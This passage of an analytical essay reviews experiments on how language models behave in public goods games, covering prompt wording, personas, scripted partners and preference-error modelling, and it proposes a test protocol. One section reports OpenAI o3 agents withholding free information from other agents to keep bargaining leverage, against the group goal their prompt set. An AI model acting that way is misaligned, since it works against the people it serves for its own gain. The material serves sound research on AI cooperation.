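Even the models that gave almost nothing in the neutral game gave about half their earnings or more under the contract, and o3-mini went from giving 7% to giving 100%. No fixed weight w on the partner's money can produce this change, because a player would keep everything in all four settings if w were below 1 and give everything in all four if w were above 1.

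The settings differ in more than vocabulary, though. Contributions help users in the privacy fund setting and the environment in the chemical plant setting, and a model may care about either. The contract benefits no outsiders, yet it raised contributions the most, so the models seem to have responded mainly to the obligation. Backmann and colleagues suggest instead that it matters whether the players are partners, as under the contract, or competitors, as in the other two settings. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the signed promise and the partnership always occur together.

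The threat of bankruptcy lowered average contributions in the moral settings from 66% to 54%. In the privacy setting with a fully contributing partner, o3-mini contributed everything in all five runs without the threat and nothing in all five runs with it.

Backmann and colleagues also tested whether the exact phrasing mattered by having GPT-4o paraphrase two of the prompts three times each. Scores moved by only 1.8 points on average. But both tested models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had contributed 100% under the original wording of the chosen public goods prompt, so their contributions could only fall. Rewording may also affect a model that strongly favors giving less than one that is close to indifferent.

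### Personas and lists of options

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller changes to the prompt. In its public goods game, each of four players can contribute up to $20, and every player receives 50% of the total. R is therefore 2, the private return is −50% and the break-even weight is one third. The prompt announced three rounds, but the researchers used only the first decision. They collected 100 answers per condition from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

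One study gave each model 14 personas, such as a gender, an education level or an occupation, and compared its contributions with those it made without a persona. Only 7 of the 56 comparisons showed a significant difference, the lowest share in any of the games. In an ultimatum game, 29 of 56 comparisons showed a significant difference in which offers the models accepted. GAMA-Bench also found that assigned roles barely changed how GPT-3.5 played.

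In another condition, the models chose from a list of amounts instead of naming their own. Across the five decisions in the study, this significantly changed the answers in 11 of 20 cases. The result is odd for the public goods game in particular, where the list contained every whole-dollar amount from 0 to 20 and so excluded almost nothing. (Wang and colleagues don't state how many of the 11 cases came from that game.)

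These counts don't measure the size of an effect. Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly $10 every time, so even a tiny shift would register as significant, while Llama's answers varied so much that only a large shift would register. The researchers plot the effect sizes but don't report the numbers.

The baseline was not neutral either. Wang and colleagues list context-neutral instructions among the rules for experiments on people, since participants may have feelings about the context. Yet their own prompt describes the pot as "a water cleaning project." It also includes a worked example in which a player gives $12, which might serve as a hint.

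In the study, DeepSeek-V3 gave significantly more than the people who played on the classroom platform used by Mei and colleagues, and Qwen gave less, while GPT-4o and Llama didn't differ significantly from them. DeepSeek-V3 gave $10, so people must have averaged less than half of their endowment, and GPT-4o was probably close to them. But in Li and Shirado's game, with the same number of players and the same R, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. Players there could only give all or nothing, and the prompt had no water project, no worked example and no announced number of rounds. The change in presentation seems to have raised GPT-4o's contributions by about half the endowment, though the two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

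### Playing against "yourself"

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared games that were meant to differ only in how the other player was described. In each game, two models played 20 rounds and each received 10 points per round. R was 1.6, so a player lost 20% of each point it gave and the break-even weight was 0.25. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. Long and Teplica told each model either that it faced another AI agent or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

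They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself, with the original and the reworded prompts.

| Model | Both told to be collective | Both neutral | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +0.3 | +3.0, then +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4, then −0.3 | +0.5, then +0.2 | +3.3, then +0.5 |
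| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1, then +0.4 | +0.2, then −0.2 | +2.0, then −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8, then −0.1 | +0.1, then −0.4 | +2.6, then −0.6 |

With the original prompts, selfish models gave much more when playing with a supposed copy of themselves. They may have done this out of self-interest. Two players who always make the same choice earn 16 points each if they give everything and 10 if they keep everything, so a selfish player that expects its copy to mirror it may give. Some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning capabilities. But all four models gave less to a supposed copy when they were collective-minded, and expecting the copy to mirror them gives them no reason to do that.

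Most of the effect disappeared with the new prompts. Across all nine combinations of instructions, the largest change fell from 4.2 points to 1.3, and the effect switched direction in 14 of 36 comparisons. However, Long and Teplica changed several things at once. Their original prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round and asked for reasons, while the new ones did neither. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes seemed suspicious of the repetition and once remarked on "the SEVENTH reminder." The new prompts also added a difference between the two conditions, because the models played "against" another AI, which the prompt called an opponent, but "with" a copy of themselves.

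In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the statement that they were playing against themselves was true. Claude Sonnet 4, when prompted to be collective, gave up to 2.5 points more if it was told this. With the original prompts in the two-player game, the same information had made it give slightly less. The evidence that models treat themselves differently from other AIs is therefore weak, and the direction of any such effect is unknown.

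### Pairs of similar models

Two paired models may be similar, whatever they believe about each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open models in all 276 combinations, including each model with itself. They measured how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs then played five rounds with R = 1.3, which gives a private return of −35% and a break-even weight of 0.54.

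Going from 0 to 1 on the similarity scale raised a player's final assets by 30% to 35%, depending on the texts used to measure similarity. The actual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.92 on one of these measures. One player can gain at the other's expense, but a pair's combined money grows only through contributions, so more similar pairs must have contributed more. If money carried over between rounds and each pair contributed a constant share of it, the increase in assets corresponds to a share roughly 20 percentage points higher.

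Potter and colleagues didn't assign similarity at random, so its link with cooperation may have another cause. Similarity still predicted cooperation across their four cooperation games after they controlled for shared model family, shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), difference in size and whether the two models were identical. Differences in general ability didn't explain the result either. The researchers acknowledge that shared training data could explain it, and nobody can measure that directly to rule it out. The players also read each other's reasoning after every round, and a model may find arguments more convincing when they resemble its own.

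### One or two players who always give

The behaviour of the other players had a clearer effect. In the neutral version of MoralSim, models contributed 34% on average when their partner always gave everything and 5% when their partner never gave. In the moral settings, these averages were 73% and 47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions varied most with its partner's behaviour in the neutral game, at 87% and 6%. Under the contract, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini gave at least 99% of their earnings even when their partner reported nothing, so the promise apparently affected them more than their partner's behaviour did.

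*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such givers in larger groups. Ten agents played ten rounds with R = 3, which makes the private return −70% and the break-even weight 0.26. Zero, one or two of the ten were scripts that contributed everything they had. The others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and after each round they saw either everyone's contribution or only the group's average. The researchers also varied whether the agents knew when the game would end. They ran each condition three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

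Without planted givers, contributions typically started near 55% of an agent's wealth, and in the baseline they fell by 3.1 points per round. People's contributions in the 1984 experiment fell at a similar rate at the same MPCR, by 2.9 points per round, although people received new tokens each round while the agents' wealth carried over.

Adding one scripted giver almost stopped the decline in contributions, and adding two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions public had about the same effect as adding one giver. Hu and colleagues report these effects as regression slopes. By the tenth round, the slopes alone amount to differences of about 26 points for one giver, 39 for two and 28 for public contributions. These figures exclude the scripted givers' own contributions.

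Simple conditional cooperation would produce much the same pattern. If each ordinary agent starts at 55% and then gives 90% of the group's average from the previous round, its contribution falls to about 21% by round 10 when there are no planted givers. With one planted giver, it declines slowly towards 47%, and with two it rises towards 64%.

Hu and colleagues interpret their results less favourably. They asked agents to predict the others' average contribution and found that agents gave less relative to their predictions when the group included two planted givers. They describe this as free-riding behind a safety net. But the predictions also cover the planted givers, who give 100%. If each of the eight ordinary agents gives 55%, the other nine players in each agent's group give 65% on average. An agent that predicts this correctly and gives the same as the other ordinary agents would appear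 to be free-riding by 10 points, which is more than the measured drop of 4 points.

After the tenth round, each agent played a single-round game with nine strangers. Agents from groups with planted givers gave no more than the rest, except for GPT-4.1 agents whose groups had both two givers and public choices. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of giving. The same is true of conditional cooperators in general, since an earlier group's generosity gives them no reason to expect generosity from strangers.

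The effect of making choices public is also ambiguous. Agents in the public groups knew that others could see their choices, but they could also see that one or two players gave everything every time. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's unusual generosity in public to a wish for approval, but their experiment doesn't separate this from imitation of those players.

### Unstable preferences or a reading of the request

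The table lists these effects in percentage points of what a player could contribute.

| Change | N | R | Effect on contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral setting instead of neutral (Backmann and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | +27 to +59 |
| Partner who gives everything instead of nothing (Backmann and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | +29 neutral, +26 moral |
| A persona (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | 2 | significant in 7 of 56 comparisons |
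| "Yourself" instead of another AI, original prompts (Long and Teplica) | 2 | 1.6 | −34 to +42 |
| The same, new prompts (Long and Teplica) | 2 | 1.6 | −13 to +5 |
| Similarity from 0 to 1 (Potter and colleagues) | 2 | 1.3 | about +20, estimated from assets |
| One or two planted givers (Hu and colleagues) | 10 | 3 | +26 or +39 by round 10 |
| Public choices (Hu and colleagues) | 10 | 3 | +28 by round 10 |

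Many of these effects are larger than the 11 points that doubling the MPCR produced in *COOPSHIFT*, and the contract changed models' contributions more than the higher return changed people's in 1984. The comparison is rough because the models and games differ. But changes that don't alter the payoffs clearly can affect contributions as much as changes that do.

The models may have no stable preference about giving, with each prompt producing its own. Alternatively, they may infer from the prompt what the user wants. A user who writes that John has signed a contract to report his earnings truthfully probably wants him to do so, while one who describes only payoffs may well want to see a player try to earn as much as possible. A model that follows the user's apparent wishes would honour the contract and keep its tokens in the neutral game, without any change in its own preferences.

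This second interpretation fits the contract results well, but it can't explain why contributions also change when the new wording contains no information about the user's wishes. In the three-player game described earlier, contributions differed by up to 29 points between English and Vietnamese versions of the same prompt. Listing every whole-dollar amount also affected contributions, although such a list doesn't favor any particular amount. Telling models "you are playing yourself" probably doesn't convey anything definite either, since its effect often changed direction when the prompts changed. Rewording doesn't always have a visible effect. In GAMA-Bench, GPT-3.5's scores varied little more across wordings than across repeated runs. Still, a contribution measured with a single prompt is poor evidence of how much a model values the other players.

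People respond to wording too. Zelmer found that they contribute more when the instructions frame the game positively. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Brañas-Garza in which people were more generous when the instructions included the sentence "Note that he relies on you." A model that gives more under a contract may be doing what most people would do. None of the five studies in this section gave people both versions of a prompt, so it is unknown whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

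## Tests that separate preference from error

People who contribute in a public goods game may care about the other players or may have misunderstood the payoffs. Economists debated these two explanations long before anyone gave the game to a language model. Some tried to separate the two by removing the reasons for kindness and measuring how much people still contributed.

### Rank pay and computer partners

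In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) had people play ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens per round. The MPCR was 0.5, so contributors lost half of each token they gave, and the break-even weight was 0.25. He reshuffled the groups after every round so nobody could build a reputation.

In one version, Andreoni paid people by the rank of their earnings within the group. The highest earner in each round received $0.95 and the others $0.87, $0.80, $0.73 and $0.65, and tied players shared the money. The total never changed, so contributions couldn't make the group richer. A selfish player still did best by keeping everything, as in the standard game, but a kind player had little reason to give. Andreoni therefore attributed contributions under rank pay to confusion. Because people in this version also saw their rank after each round, he added a third version that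 showed the ranks but paid normal earnings.

Houser and Kurzban used computer partners instead in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002). Participants played ten rounds with either three other people or three computer players, with 50 tokens per round and the same MPCR. Houser and Kurzban fixed the computers' contributions in advance and told participants the total before each decision. With computer partners, a contribution therefore couldn't benefit another person or raise the computers' contributions.

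| Version | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, standard game | 56.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Andreoni, ranks shown, normal pay | 45.8% | 9.0% | 22.8% |
| Andreoni, paid by rank | 32.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Houser and Kurzban, human partners | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| Houser and Kurzban, computer partners | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |

People gave a little over half as much to groups of computers as to groups of people, so Houser and Kurzban attributed 54% of contributions in the standard game to confusion. Andreoni reached a similar conclusion by counting the people who gave anything. On average over the ten rounds, he attributed 43% of these cases to kindness and 33% to confusion, and the other 23% could be either.

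Andreoni's result is less clear when measured in tokens contributed. Contributions under rank pay equal 28% of those in the standard game. The difference between rank pay and showing ranks without changing pay, which he attributes to kindness, equals another 23%. The remaining 48% disappeared when people saw their ranks, which may have either cleared up their confusion or discouraged kindness.

The two experiments also led to different explanations of why contributions fall over the rounds. Andreoni suggests that kind people give up when others don't reciprocate. Houser and Kurzban found that contributions fell by 32 points with computer partners and by only 11 with human partners, so learning the payoffs could account for the whole decline. Andreoni's figures are compatible with this. Contributions fell by 27 points under rank pay, where little of the giving was out of kindness, and by about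 30 in the standard game.

### Objections to counting the rest as confusion

Both methods count all remaining contributions as confusion, although some may have other causes. Andreoni acknowledges that a very selfless person might accept the lowest rank, and that paying by rank makes the rules harder to follow. Either would inflate the estimate of confusion. Participants with computer partners may have given to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy, or they may not have believed the instructions. Houser and Kurzban, however, suspect that their computer version made the payoffs easier to see, which would make their estimate of confusion too low.

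Strategy also explains part of the difference between human and computer partners. Houser and Kurzban kept their human groups together for ten rounds, so a selfish person could give early to encourage the others. That reason disappears in the last round, but the difference there was 37 points, compared with an average of 24. Kindness therefore probably explains some of the difference too, though the estimate comes from only 20 people in five human groups.

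### Which designs work for language models

Paying by rank is hard to transfer to language models, because they receive no money. The payment is only a sentence in the prompt that adds a competitive goal and an extra calculation. In Andreoni's experiment, showing people their ranks was enough to cut their contributions by almost half. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also showed their agents the ranks, so some of the free-riding by reasoning models in that game may have been a response to the ranking.

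The test with computer partners is easier to adapt to language models. An experimenter can tell the model that the other players are scripts and that nobody receives their tokens. A model that contributed out of concern for others should then stop, while one that misread the payoffs should continue. Experiments on language models already use scripted partners often, but mainly to control what the other players contribute. In GAMA-Bench, for example, the nine agents didn't know that the tenth was a script, so concern for others would still have been a reason to contribute.

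Some of the objections also apply to language models. A model can't save the experimenters money, but it may contribute because it thinks the user wants it to. Calling the partners scripts may also suggest to the model that it is taking a test. Labels for the other player have had unstable effects in past experiments.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Researchers can also leave the social motive in place, vary the payoffs and estimate preferences from people's choices. Goeree, Laury and colleagues (2002) used this method to estimate how much individuals valued others' earnings. They also named confusion and error among the plausible causes of contributions.

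Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a version for language models. Their Preference-Behavior Model, or PBM, is a statistical model with one part for what a player wants and another for how imperfectly it pursues it. The first part gives every outcome of a two-player game a value:

value = [μ((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + gE] / 10

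X is the player's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is an environmental outcome, such as damage avoided. The player puts weight μ on money, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. The weight on the gap between the two players' earnings is q, which is negative for a player who likes inequality, and the weight on the environment is g. The absolute values of μ, q and g add up to 1, and dividing by 10 expresses the value in units of one round's endowment. If q and g are zero, the weight on others used in earlier sections is w = a/(1 − a), so a = 0.5 means that the player values the partner's tokens as much as its own.

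The second part allows for five departures from perfect play. A player may discount the future, valuing a token in the next round at δ tokens now. It may also, with probability ω, look only one step ahead and ignore later rounds.

In a three-round game, selfishness, short-sightedness and concern for the partner can lead to different contributions. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner always copies the player's last contribution. Each token then costs the player 0.4 now and brings in 0.8 in the next round, if there is one. A selfish player who plans ahead gives everything in the first two rounds and nothing in the last, provided its discount factor δ is above 0.5. A selfish player who considers only the current round never gives. A player who puts a weight w above 0.5 on the partner's payoff also gives in the last round.

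The third departure is imprecise choice. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × value), so the best option is the most likely, and mistakes become rarer as the value they lose or the precision β increases. In a single round, a selfish player with β = 20 would give an average of 0.8 of its 10 tokens at a private return of −40% and 4 at −5%. Its contributions rise steeply with the return even though it gives no weight to its partner's payoff.

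Fourth, a bias b makes the player more or less likely to repeat its last choice. Finally, with probability ε the player has a lapse and picks any of the 11 possible contributions at random. Lapses average 5 tokens whatever the return, so varying the return helps distinguish them from imprecise choice. The probability of a choice is then

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(planning ahead) + ω × P(one step)] + ε/11

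where both probabilities in the square brackets already include imprecision and the repetition bias.

Abels and colleagues estimate the parameters by considering many combinations of preferences and errors. Each combination assigns a probability to every choice the language model made, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the combination fits. The researchers combine this measure with their prior assumptions to get a range of plausible values for each parameter. The ranges are wide if several combinations fit about equally well.

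### Three games and 24 personas

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner and chose a number from 0 to 10 in each round. The prompt included the partner's rule. In the public goods game, a contributor lost between 2.5% and 47.5% of each token. Contributions also helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.

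In the second game, players risked losing part of what they kept unless their combined contributions were large enough. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The experiment had about 315,000 episodes, with 1,400 planned for each combination of game, language model and instruction.

The instructions came from 24 personas, each with its own mix of priorities. One persona cares only about its own material outcome, while another wants the largest possible gap between the players. In a control condition, the models had no persona. The researchers know what each player was supposed to want, so they can use the personas to check the method.

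The estimates recovered the extremes well. The estimated share a averaged 0.05 in the games for personas meant to give no weight to their partner's money, and 0.93 for those meant to give it all the weight. Finer differences largely disappeared, with intended weights of one third and one half producing average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

Abels and colleagues also used each fit to predict choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. The full PBM predicted these choices better than versions that assumed the intended preferences, even when those versions could fit the errors freely. It also did better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed almost perfect play, so estimating both preferences and errors helps with prediction. They plot the accuracy but don't give the figures in the text. They also don't report the fitted error parameters for each language model, so readers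 can't compare how often Gemma, Muse and Qwen lapsed or failed to plan.

### Generous answers and selfish play

Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five that the researchers designed. In one, a model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in another it can pay to retire emission permits. Without a persona, all three models gave the recipient's money about the same weight as their own in these tests, which matches the weight of 1 that Mei and colleagues estimated for early chatbots. In all three games, however, the estimated weight on the partner's money was close to zero.

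The difference matters for prediction. In every game, a fit based only on the tests predicted lower earnings than each language model achieved. The comparison used only final rounds, so failure to plan ahead can't explain the gap.

Part of the gap may come from how the other player was described. The tests described a recipient, while the games described a partner that followed an announced rule, such as copying the last move. A language model may reasonably treat such a partner as a program and be less generous to it, much as people gave less to Houser and Kurzban's computers. Researchers could check this by running the games with a partner described as a person, or the tests with a recipient described as a program.

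### Can one identify preference and error separately?

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting both parts together may not separate them uniquely. A low contribution can come from little concern for the partner, heavy discounting or short-sighted planning. Varying the partner and the number of rounds helps to distinguish these causes, as in the three-round example, but the result also depends on the prior assumptions. These favour careful planning and few lapses, so when preferences and errors explain the choices equally well, the method tends to attribute them to preferences.

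A bigger problem is that the five departures don't include a mistaken belief about the payoffs. A selfish language model might believe that it receives everything a token produces. In the example with returns of 0.6 and 0.8, it would expect 1.4 tokens for each token it gives, a gain of 0.4. A model that understands the game and has a = 0.5 gives half weight to its own loss of 0.4 and half to its partner's gain of 0.8, so it values the same contribution at 0.2. The second value is half the first whatever the returns are, so both models favor giving in the same cases, and a different precision makes up for the factor of two. In a single-round game, PBM would therefore record the mistake as full concern for the partner.

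Comparing games gives some protection against mistaking an error for a preference. A misreading of one payoff formula shouldn't carry over to a game with a different formula, whereas a preference should. Abels and colleagues used preferences fitted in one game to predict choices in another. These predictions usually matched the actual choices at least as often as the choices of an ideal player with the intended preferences did. Estimates from two different games also agreed with each other about as well as with the intended preferences. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect more than a mistake in one game, though all the games used a single description and each persona a single wording.

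The personas test only the preference part of PBM, because nobody knows the true error rates. Researchers could test the error part by replacing a fifth of a model's recorded choices with random numbers. If the method works, the estimated lapse rate should rise by roughly 20 percentage points while the estimated preferences stay the same.

### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separated unwillingness from inability by automating parts of the task. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The prompt told all agents to maximise the system's overall revenue.

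Sending information is like contributing in a public goods game at R = N, because neither lowers the agent's own payoff. Even the slightest concern for others, or a willingness to follow the instruction, is reason enough to help. An agent that withholds information therefore either wants to do better than the others, misunderstands the situation, or fails to do what it intends.

In one version, the software requested every missing piece automatically and the agents only had to respond, so poor results would point to a failure to share. In another, the software answered every request truthfully, so poor results would point to trouble with asking for information or submitting tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple cooperative script completed. The last column shows how many of the agents' "private thoughts," short notes written in each round, mentioned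 withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
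| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0% |

The clearest contrast is between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the software answered requests, o3 did almost as well as the script, but it did badly when it had to answer them itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did badly when it had to ask. Both would have looked uncooperative if judged only by total output.

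The researchers also classify o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but this is less convincing. Its completion rate was 50% when it did everything itself and 17% when the software made the requests, although unwillingness to share should have hurt it in both versions. It also submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%, and failing to submit those tasks isn't a refusal to help anyone. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it with messages.

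When senders earned a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, whereas explicit instructions to ask, share and submit raised it by 83%. This suggests that o3 responded to its own gain even though the prompt had given it a group goal. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers also consider unwilling, improved more with the instructions than with the bonus, so it may have been partly unsure what to do.

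### Do the private thoughts explain the choices?

The researchers searched 8,807 private thoughts for phrases such as "withhold" and "bargaining position" and concluded that many of the failures were deliberate. This method is crude because it counts, for example, any use of the word "leverage," even if an agent writes that it will leverage its data to help others. Such false matches can't fully explain why o3's 39% is so far above the other models' figures, but phrase counts can't establish a motive.

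It is also doubtful whether the thoughts caused the choices. According to the paper, agents wrote their thoughts before acting, but the prompt's required format puts the actions first. A language model writes its answer in order, so thoughts that come after the actions can't have influenced them. They may be explanations made up afterwards, as the researchers mention. The thoughts could still affect later rounds, because agents saw what they had written earlier. Models such as o3 also reason out of sight before they answer.

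Researchers could test whether an agent's thoughts have an effect by editing the ones it sees from earlier rounds. If replacing bargaining language with neutral notes made o3 share more, its thoughts would at least have influenced its later choices. When the researchers hid earlier thoughts, o3's output rose by 22%, but they also hid the other agents' revenues and the public messages, so the rise may have had another cause.

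### A protocol for the public goods game

These methods suggest a fairly simple test in which ten players have 20 tokens each and make a single decision, so there are no later rounds to plan for. The experimenter runs the game with three values of R. At R = 0, contributions vanish. At R = 2, only a player with enough concern for others should give. At R = 15, everyone gains by giving. Each decision comes from a new copy of the model with no memory of the other decisions.

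Separate copies of the model answer a comprehension question about the same prompt: if you contribute one more token and nobody else changes anything, how does your own total change? For the three values of R, the correct answers are −1, −0.8 and +0.5. A model that mistakes R for its own return would answer −1, +1 and +14. The copies that make the decision shouldn't see this question, because it could teach them the payoffs. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model uses the calculation when it plays, as the experiment by Huynh and colleagues showed.

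In half the trials, the prompt describes the other nine players as people who keep what they earn. In the other half, it describes them as scripts with fixed contributions and adds that nobody receives their tokens. Comparing the two halves distinguishes a player who values others' tokens as much as its own from a selfish player who mistakes R for its own return, which changing R does not do.

The experimenter also varies the goal, stating none in half of the prompts and telling the model in the other half to finish with as many tokens as possible. If the model contributes without a stated goal but stops under the selfish one, it probably understood the payoffs, since a model that had misread them would keep contributing.

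Some copies also predict the others' average contribution before deciding how much to give. Only a conditional cooperator should give more when it expects the others to give more. Only some copies should make predictions, because asking for them can change contributions. Asking lowered people's contributions in Zelmer's analysis, but similar questions raised language models' contributions in the work of Muralidharan and colleagues.

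The table shows what each explanation predicts. The first three columns assume human partners and no stated goal.

| Explanation | R = 0 | R = 2 | R = 15 | R = 2, scripts | R = 2, selfish goal | Stated own gain per token at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed selfishness | keeps | keeps | gives | keeps | keeps | −0.8 |
| Concern for others (w above 0.44) | keeps | gives | gives | keeps | keeps if it adopts the goal | −0.8 |
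| Conditional cooperation | keeps | follows its prediction | gives | keeps | keeps if it adopts the goal | −0.8 |
| Selfish, takes R for its own return | keeps | gives | gives | gives | gives | +1 |
| Selfish but imprecise | gives a little | gives slightly more | gives most | same as with people | same as without a goal | −0.8 |
| Habit of contributing | gives | gives | gives | gives | gives | any |
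| Remembered rule to free-ride | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | any |
| Random choice | about half | about half | about half | about half | about half | any |

No single column distinguishes all the explanations, so the experimenter needs every combination. Three returns, two kinds of partner and two goals make twelve conditions. With 400 copies in each, a language model makes 4,800 decisions, and the margin of error on a contribution rate is at most about 5 percentage points. Repeating everything in three wordings brings the total to 14,400 decisions. The repetition is worthwhile because wording alone can change contributions considerably. If a new wording shifts all contributions but leaves the differences between conditions intact, the explanation still holds. If the differences change too, the result applies only to the prompt that produced it.
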